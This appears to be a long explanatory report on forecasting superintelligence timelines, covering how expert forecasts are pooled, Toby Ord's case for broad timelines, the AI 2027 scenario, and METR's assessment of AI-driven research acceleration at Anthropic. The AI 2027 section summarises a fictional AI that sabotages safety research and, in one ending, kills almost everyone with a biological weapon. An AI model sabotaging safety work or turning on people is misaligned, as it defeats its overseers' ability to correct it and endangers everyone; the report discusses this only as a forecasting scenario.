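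Averaging two experts' probabilities makes sense if one of them is about right and we can't tell which, while averaging their percentiles is better suited to cases where their errors tend to cancel, so that the truth probably lies between them. AI forecasting usually seems closer to the first case. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon and someone who thinks AI research will run short of chips or ideas disagree about how the world works, and the truth may not lie between their views.

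Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gives a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a "median of medians" of 2039, assuming no catastrophe happens and nobody slows AI down. A median of medians combines the forecasters' dates rather than their probabilities. If Sentinel also took medians for the ends of its range, we can learn little from the 22-year width about how much its members disagree.

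In the 2023 survey, the average answer for when every occupation would have a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The median was 70 years. Adamczewski therefore rules out averaging the dates and compares the mean and median of the probabilities at each date. The median produced a narrower distribution for every milestone he examined, starting later and finishing earlier. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether he pools dates or probabilities, and says he has very little confidence that it is better.

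Statisticians often recommend another rule, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person gives 10% and another 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean gives 3.2%. If the second person instead gives 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean gives 1.0%. That is right if the second person has a good reason for such confidence. In the survey, however, many people answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, unless somebody else answered 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Adamczewski could apply the rule only by capping the extreme answers at an arbitrary level, which then largely determined the result.

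The thin shaded band that often surrounds a survey's combined curve is a confidence interval for the average opinion, not the result of any of these rules. It shrinks as more people reply. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the survey had almost four times as many respondents, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents' views had not moved closer together. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

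### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord argued that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is "a broad distribution over AI timelines", and that people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct.

Ord gives two reasons for wide intervals. First, many intelligent and well-informed people disagree, and they draw on different fields and kinds of evidence that no one person can judge. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to be nearly sure that all the others are wrong, even though the others are about as likely to be right. Second, the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord found that every 80% interval in Epoch AI's 2023 collection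 of leading forecasts was at least fifty years wide.

Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. A doubling is well short of an intelligence explosion. His interval is skewed towards later dates even on a logarithmic scale, since the near end is a quarter of the median wait and the far end is about eight times the median wait.

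He thinks a policymaker who understood such a distribution would sum it up as "no idea when it will happen", though he admits that this undersells it a little. A distribution with a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years gives a government plenty to act on.

Some of the disagreement that Ord describes arises because forecasters use different milestones. He contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. As Ord himself warns, these are different events, and the second might lag behind the first. Anyone who pools forecasts without matching the definitions will get an interval that is wide partly because the forecasts are about different events.

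Ord's second reason has also weakened since March. Kokotajlo's August interval for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. That milestone comes earlier than the one Ord cited, so the comparison is loose, but Kokotajlo is now a poor example of short timelines with a long tail. His colleagues Halstead and Lifland still fit Ord's description.

### Do some experts know more?

One reply to Ord is that some experts are better informed than others, so a forecaster should give them more weight. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers can use models that nobody outside has seen, and they know how much those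 models help with their own work. But they have also chosen to work on something they presumably expect to succeed, and their employers benefit when people believe it will. The difference could therefore reflect knowledge, selection or both.

The interval can also stay wide when experts get unequal weights. If the early expert of the two whose ranges don't overlap gets 80% of the weight, the pooled 90th percentile moves from 2080 to 2060, which is still 25 years later than the early expert's own. The late expert has no effect on the upper end only if the early one gets at least 90% of the weight. A forecaster needs very good grounds for trusting one camp that much, and 25 interviews aren't enough.

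A version of the reply that is harder to answer is that averaging loses information when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start from an even chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so someone who has both should have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but averaging leaves the probability at 80%. A group whose members know different things can therefore justifiably be more confident than any of its members.

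But forecasters in this field mostly use the same evidence and each other's forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's later dates in particular. Counting his forecast and Lifland's as two opinions would count much of the same reasoning twice.

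Forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows a group of individual forecasters. It shows that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. They seem to be reacting to the same news from different starting points. This supports Ord on the main question, because when people share most of their data and still disagree, the cause is unlikely to be a few facts that only some of them know. But it also makes pooling less useful, since averaging can't remove an error that the whole group makes.

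### Planning for the early dates

Other critics accept the wide distribution but think people should plan mainly for its early part. If transformative AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared for it, so each person's work may matter more. An early arrival is also easier to plan for because the world will still resemble the present one, and the preparations may remain useful if transformative AI comes later.

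This argument is about what to do and doesn't change the probabilities. Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and got a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Suppose that an hour of work aimed at the current term does three times as much good as an hour aimed at any other. Weighting the probabilities accordingly gives the current term 84 / (84 + 35 + 13 + 24), or 54%, of the total. Someone could therefore reasonably spend over half of their time on a possibility they consider only 28% likely. Other people might see this and mistakenly conclude that they expect the milestone within the term.

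Ord agrees with hedging in this way and thinks governments do far too little of it, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may do too much. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, loses only a fifth of its expected value. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, it loses half. Even then, a slow project that would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick one is still the better choice, unless the early years should get extra weight for the reasons the critics give. How much extra weight depends on what people could accomplish in those years, which a distribution over dates doesn't show.

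## Scenarios, and forecasts that hold only on a condition

A scenario describes one possible route to an intelligence explosion and gives a date for each step. Each date holds only if the earlier steps happen as described. Many numerical forecasts also depend on conditions, usually stated in a short clause that people leave out when they quote the date.

### What *AI 2027* dated

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The dates below come from the launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and from Eli Lifland's account in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk.

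| When | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes the company's software progress 1.5 times as fast as people alone could |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the company's leading model |
| Mid-2027 | The intelligence explosion takes AI past human level |
| Early 2028 | AI reaches superintelligence |
| About 2029 | AI has automated most of the economy |
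| 2030 | In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

The story splits into two endings when the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, the story ends in the killing. If they slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which works.

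### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The story's date came from Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which was 2027 at the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Thomas Larsen then reworked the draft for over a year. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of AGI, and hundreds of people reviewed the text.

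The project forecast computing power early and used that forecast directly in the story. Its forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would be after that, came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole explosion by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The year 2027 therefore did not come from the model that the project published with the scenario.

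Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. For the main points, such as the date and how far the government gets involved, they chose roughly what they thought most likely. Many details had to be improbable. For example, he gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the particular goals it has in the story.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the story less realistic. Suppose there are five kinds of upheaval, each with an independent 3% chance of happening in any month. In each month, most likely none of them happens, but there is a 97% chance of at least one within two years. A story without upheavals would therefore be the most likely sequence but a poor guide to those two years. Lifland thinks the story probably includes too few surprises.

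### How a mode became a prediction

By the time *AI 2027* appeared, its authors' medians were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. Astral Codex Ten disclosed this on launch day, added that the date would be "annoying to change", and suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". That reading implies a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as fast as in the story.

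The scenario has a superhuman coder, the forerunner of the Automated Coder milestone, in early 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published on the same website, gave these dates for it after adjusting for factors outside their models:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
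| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for the project. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its explanation of why it disagreed, puts its median at November 2033. The year in the project's title, 2027, was earlier than all three medians and matched FutureSearch's 10th percentile. Such a gap is normal for forecasts with a long late tail, but the title gives only one year, and few readers look for the table of estimates behind it.

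The newspapers that announced a delay in January 2026 compared an old mode with a new model run. The AI Futures Project also objected that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied it was once confident in a 2027 date. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and published its authors' past medians for AGI, conceding that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently.

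| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, by roughly two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, but they got the starting point wrong. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is very rough because the project worked it out from a single probability he had given on Metaculus.

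The mistaken version spread. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report based on one in the Independent, said that the "doom timeline" had moved back by several years, yet it also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the project's estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) wrote that the project had put its "2027 theory" back by about four years, and that the original had struck him as close to fortune-telling. That complaint is reasonable for a story with a year in its title, but it hardly applies to forecasts whose 80% intervals are decades wide.

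### Conditions in trends and in scenarios

A forecast that extends a trend also depends on conditions, but the forecaster doesn't have to write them down. While METR's time horizons were doubling every few months, investors kept supplying more money, factories kept supplying more chips, and no government stopped a company from training a model. Anyone who extends the trend assumes all of this will continue. In a scenario, such assumptions appear as events that a reader can dispute. For example, a reader who expects governments to step in before mid-2027 can identify where the story goes wrong and work out what would happen instead.

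*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise that turned such disagreements into numbers. Participants wrote scenarios and reviewed them in groups of three. For each scenario, they estimated what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw the scenario come true up to a given stage. Their answers were conditional forecasts, and someone who gave very different dates for two stages had identified an event between them that mattered to their forecast.

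Other scenario writers present several possible futures. CFG, a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and used them to construct a varied set of scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the oil company Shell start in a similar way. Readers who see several scenarios are less likely to take one of them for a prediction. But a set of scenarios gives no distribution over dates until someone assigns a probability to each one.

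### From scenarios to a distribution

If the scenarios do not overlap and together cover everything that could happen, the chance that a milestone arrives by some date is a weighted sum:

P(by date t) = Σ (probability of the scenario) × P(by date t, given the scenario)

Weighting scenarios by probability works only if each scenario covers a broad class of futures. The probability that every detail of *AI 2027* comes true is practically zero, so forecasters assign the weight to a broader scenario such as "AI research enters a fast feedback loop", of which *AI 2027* is one example.

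Suppose a forecaster considers three such classes and asks whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance by the end of 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback loop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Steady trend | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Deliberate slowdown | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.396 |

The forecaster should give a chance of about 40%. If news moves 0.1 of the probability from the slowdown to the fast loop, the total rises by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.02), to about 48%. A small error in the chance within a scenario can matter much less. If the chance under a slowdown were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the total would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Here the forecast depends more on a judgement about what governments and companies will do than on a technical question about how AI would progress during a slowdown.

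To find the 80% interval, the forecaster needs a whole distribution for each scenario. The next table uses lognormal distributions that match the chances above and counts the wait in years from the start of 2027.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th divided by 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback loop | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Steady trend | 2.2 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 7 |
| Deliberate slowdown | 6.6 | 15.0 | 34.2 | 5 |
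| Combined | 1.5 | 5.7 | 22.1 | 15 |

The combined interval runs from the middle of 2028 to early 2049. Its early end comes almost entirely from the fast loop and its late end from the other two scenarios, so it covers both the gap between scenarios and the uncertainty within each. The combined variance exactly equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of their means. The combined forecast is therefore always more spread out than the average scenario, but it can be narrower than the widest one. Here the slowdown's interval is 28 years wide and the combined interval is 21, although the combined interval is by far the widest in proportion to the wait.

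Moving 0.1 of probability from the slowdown to the fast loop would also lower the combined median from 5.7 years to 4.2.

### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out the slowdown scenario. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no serious supply chain disruption. The August 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues were conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible.

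In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest SAR forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The August forecasts assumed full speed, while the November condition allows minor delays. That change would push the dates later, if anything, so it cannot explain why they moved earlier. The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

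The post's title puts an intelligence explosion in 2027 without stating the condition. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a remark by Kokotajlo that also omits the condition, although the article stresses that such claims are contested.

In the three-scenario example, excluding the slowdown leaves a total probability of 0.7, of which 0.39 is on the milestone arriving by the end of 2030. That is 56%, so the same forecaster can truthfully say "56%, if nobody slows AI down" and, without that clause, "40%". For SAR in 2027, suppose "probably" means 60% without a slowdown and the chance is 10% with one. A 20% chance of a slowdown would then lower the overall figure to 50%.

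In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi disagrees with the project and puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes separately that these timelines would lengthen if companies or governments paced or paused development. The project's forecast assumes no pause. If his does too, the two disagree about the technology, but if his figure already allows for a pause or slower pace, they may hardly disagree about it.

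### What the pauses of 2026 change

AI companies had already slowed some of their work deliberately by the time of the November forecast. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

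Such pauses probably have little direct effect on the date of SAR. A pause of a few weeks delays a company by at most that long, and perhaps by less if its researchers keep working with the models they already have. A pause at one company also delays the first SAR by no more than that company's lead. If OpenAI were on course for September 2027 and a competitor for December, a year-long pause at OpenAI alone would delay the first SAR by three months. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that need not delay SAR, which a company would first use internally.

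The pauses matter more as evidence about the weights. In April 2025 a forecaster could doubt that any leading company would stop training a model over safety concerns. Two have now done so, at least in part. That should raise the probability of a longer slowdown, but not enormously, because a company that stops for two weeks has not shown that it would stop for a year while its competitors carried on. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown lasts only a few months and hardly changes the later dates, so a forecaster who is sure of a slowdown still has to estimate how long it would last.

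Combining the project's forecasts with a probability of slowdown raises another difficulty. A full-speed forecast estimates what would happen if nobody slowed down, but the weighted sum needs the chance of SAR in the futures where nobody actually does. These differ if rapid progress tends to provoke a slowdown, which is plausible, since OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own agents.

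Suppose AI research is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow course. At full speed, the chance of SAR before 2028 is 90% on the fast course and 10% on the slow one, so the full-speed forecast is 50%. Now suppose people slow down in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, always by enough to prevent SAR before 2028. Research continues at full speed in the remaining 65% of cases, but most of these are on the slow course, so SAR arrives before 2028 in only about 35% of the cases without a slowdown. The overall chance is therefore 22.5%, not the 32.5% obtained by multiplying 65% by the full-speed forecast.

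Lifland and colleagues hope that the condition on their forecast will not be met. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the industry and then by international agreement. If that happens and SAR does not arrive in 2027, their forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, because its condition was not met.

### Does the detail mislead?

Each detail added to a story can only lower the probability that all of it is true. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Yet readers often find a detailed story more likely, because names and dates make it easier to imagine than a bare claim. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neural science and a critic of the AI industry, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller, tportal reports. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario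 "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that one aim was to reach a wide audience this way. Readers who give the date more credence because the story is gripping are making a mistake, and the authors had some reason to foresee it. They added a second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident, but the explosion happens in the same year in both endings.

The case for detailed scenarios is that writing one out exposes gaps that a general argument can hide. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they help. An attempt to write an ending for *AI 2027* in which humanity slowed down for long enough to be safe, even if the safety problems proved hard, failed because the international politics could not be made believable. Participants in the forecasting workshop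 also generally found writing their scenarios more useful than discussing them.

Detail also gives critics specific claims to check. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Because its scenario includes an estimate of how much AI would be speeding up research in early 2026, the project could later compare the scenario's pace with actual events.

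This is a good defence of using scenarios to find weak points in a plan, but it gives little support to the date of the explosion. The predictions that people can check soonest mostly extend existing trends, so their success is little evidence of what happens once AI does the research. The project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story, after the company has just built a superhuman coder but before the intelligence explosion, because that is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

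## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The forecasters who changed their dates in November 2026 did so mainly because of one measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Whether AI already speeds up AI research is a question about the present, so in principle it doesn't require a forecast, but most of the evidence is inside a few companies. People who have read the same limited public evidence give estimates ranging from a slight speedup to nearly double the pace.

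AI-driven acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would if AI did none of the research. Labour uplift is how many times more productive research staff are with AI than without it. Labour uplift is larger than acceleration because research also needs chips, and a week-long experiment still takes a week however productive the person who set it up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

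The measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October. Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

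The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's description of all this at length. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped, partway through, a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

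The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval covers error in the fit, but the choice of analysis matters more. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

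The 1.9 figure depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the recent one. METR cautions that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for those years were 25% higher than the actual one, the figure would fall to 1.5.

The recent rate also depends on a few models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but concedes that the public models alone would be consistent with progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise keeping its old pace.

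*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis by forecastingaifutures, suggested that Mythos Preview had used more training compute than the trend implied, so the jump might be temporary. METR has since seen the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is good evidence against the simplest rival explanation, but others remain, such as more staff or better data.

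METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In its summary, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR attributes this view to "most" of its staff on the project and says they still disagree among themselves. They had not expected a large acceleration, because research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power.

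### AI's share of the acceleration

A company can speed up for many reasons, so METR also had to judge how much of the change came from AI. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It calls this very uncertain.

The table shows what the two judgements imply together, if AI's share applies to the excess over the earlier pace.

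| Overall pace, compared with before | AI responsible for 50% | AI responsible for 80% | AI responsible for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use 1.7 for the AI-driven acceleration, close to the middle of the table. The top row shows a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so someone who believes the top row need not have been surprised.

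According to Ramez Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they do not settle how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute rules out one of those inputs but not all of them, so its 80% figure could be too high even if its estimate of the overall pace is right.

Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's figure. In August, its public risk report put the gain from AI at less than a doubling of research speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had less confidence in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. METR also read the private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the differences in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central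 estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

### What the staff say, and what a trial found

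Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with a model called Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

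*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a stricter meaning to claims that AI multiplies productivity. An uplift of 4 should mean that the company would value having AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was already worth that much. Someone who says "12 times" after AI writes a program in minutes is probably counting only the time saved on that program, not the rest of the week's work.

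Output figures can also be disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must still have made researchers more than twice as productive. His argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as before.

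The reasoning is that people would not produce so much code unless the work around it had kept up somewhat. For example, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only code has grown eightfold, output has grown by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. If code has a weight of one third, output has doubled. But AI can write long-winded code and code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which would make the eightfold figure much weaker evidence of faster research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

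A controlled experiment would avoid these problems, but METR has found it hard to run one. Its first trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. Its next trial gave no reliable answer, partly because developers who were unwilling to work without AI did not take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not properly record the time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

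METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone used AI to do the same job, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released about four months apart. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result and did not measure the gain over working without AI, but random assignment makes it better evidence of growing uplift than the polls.

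We can also check whether the staff's claims fit METR's estimate. In Kwa's small model of the feedback loop, with his middle value for the importance of labour, a 12-fold uplift makes software research 12^0.21, or 1.7, times as fast. This equals the AI Futures Project's figure for AI-driven acceleration, but that figure covers all AI progress, part of which comes from larger training runs. If software provided half of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. That would take an uplift of about 65, which is more than even the staff claim. Either extra labour is worth more than Kwa assumed, or AI has sped up AI progress by a factor of less than 1.7.

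### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this material, but not what it contained.

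Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's reasons in a reply quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

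The redactions may mean that METR's staff had stronger grounds than they could publish, which is how Mowshowitz reads them. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. It eventually found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't very confident in that finding. METR's own staff disagree on the question, and outsiders have to rely on its judgement because they can't see the removed evidence.

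Critics also doubt METR's independence, since it needs the companies' cooperation to do this work. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Anthropic was preparing to go public in the same month, so it had a commercial reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress. These concerns are a good reason to want a second estimate, though they don't show that this one is wrong.

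Other companies have begun to publish a little more. *AI #196*, by TheZvi, reports that OpenAI released a record of its models' perplexity over time and asked competitors to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a regular series would show changes in the pace of training without relying on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Google has released some figures on the tasks that AI completes for its researchers. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

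### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 was far more than they had expected. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. They estimated that the real world was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

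They estimated a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
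| Simulations filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, keeps improving at the recent pace, without further acceleration, until it matches the best human's. For example, if AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, the best researcher was three standard deviations above that, and AI gained one standard deviation every four months, it would match the best researcher in September 2027. At half that pace it would take until September 2028, so doubling the pace brings the date forward by a year even if the pace never rises again. The forecasters' own result was July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

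The labour-uplift method extrapolates the staff's own estimates exponentially. If a 12-fold uplift in October 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach 100-fold in the autumn of 2027 and nearly 400-fold by mid-2028, so the forecast date for SAR depends on how much uplift SAR requires. Lifland and colleagues point out that the self-reports may be too high. They also think exponential growth may be too slow, since it ignores how automation affects progress.

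The forecasters' third method used Anthropic's automation index, which classifies the company's research tasks by how much of the work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If February is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in about February 2027 and 99% in about June. The forecasters' date of late 2027 falls between the S-curve's dates and the straight line's. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the same data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausibly following by the end of that year.

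The index has two weaknesses as a guide to SAR. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and "leading" a task under supervision is much easier than doing research without the best human researchers. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate, in which case both curves are wrong.

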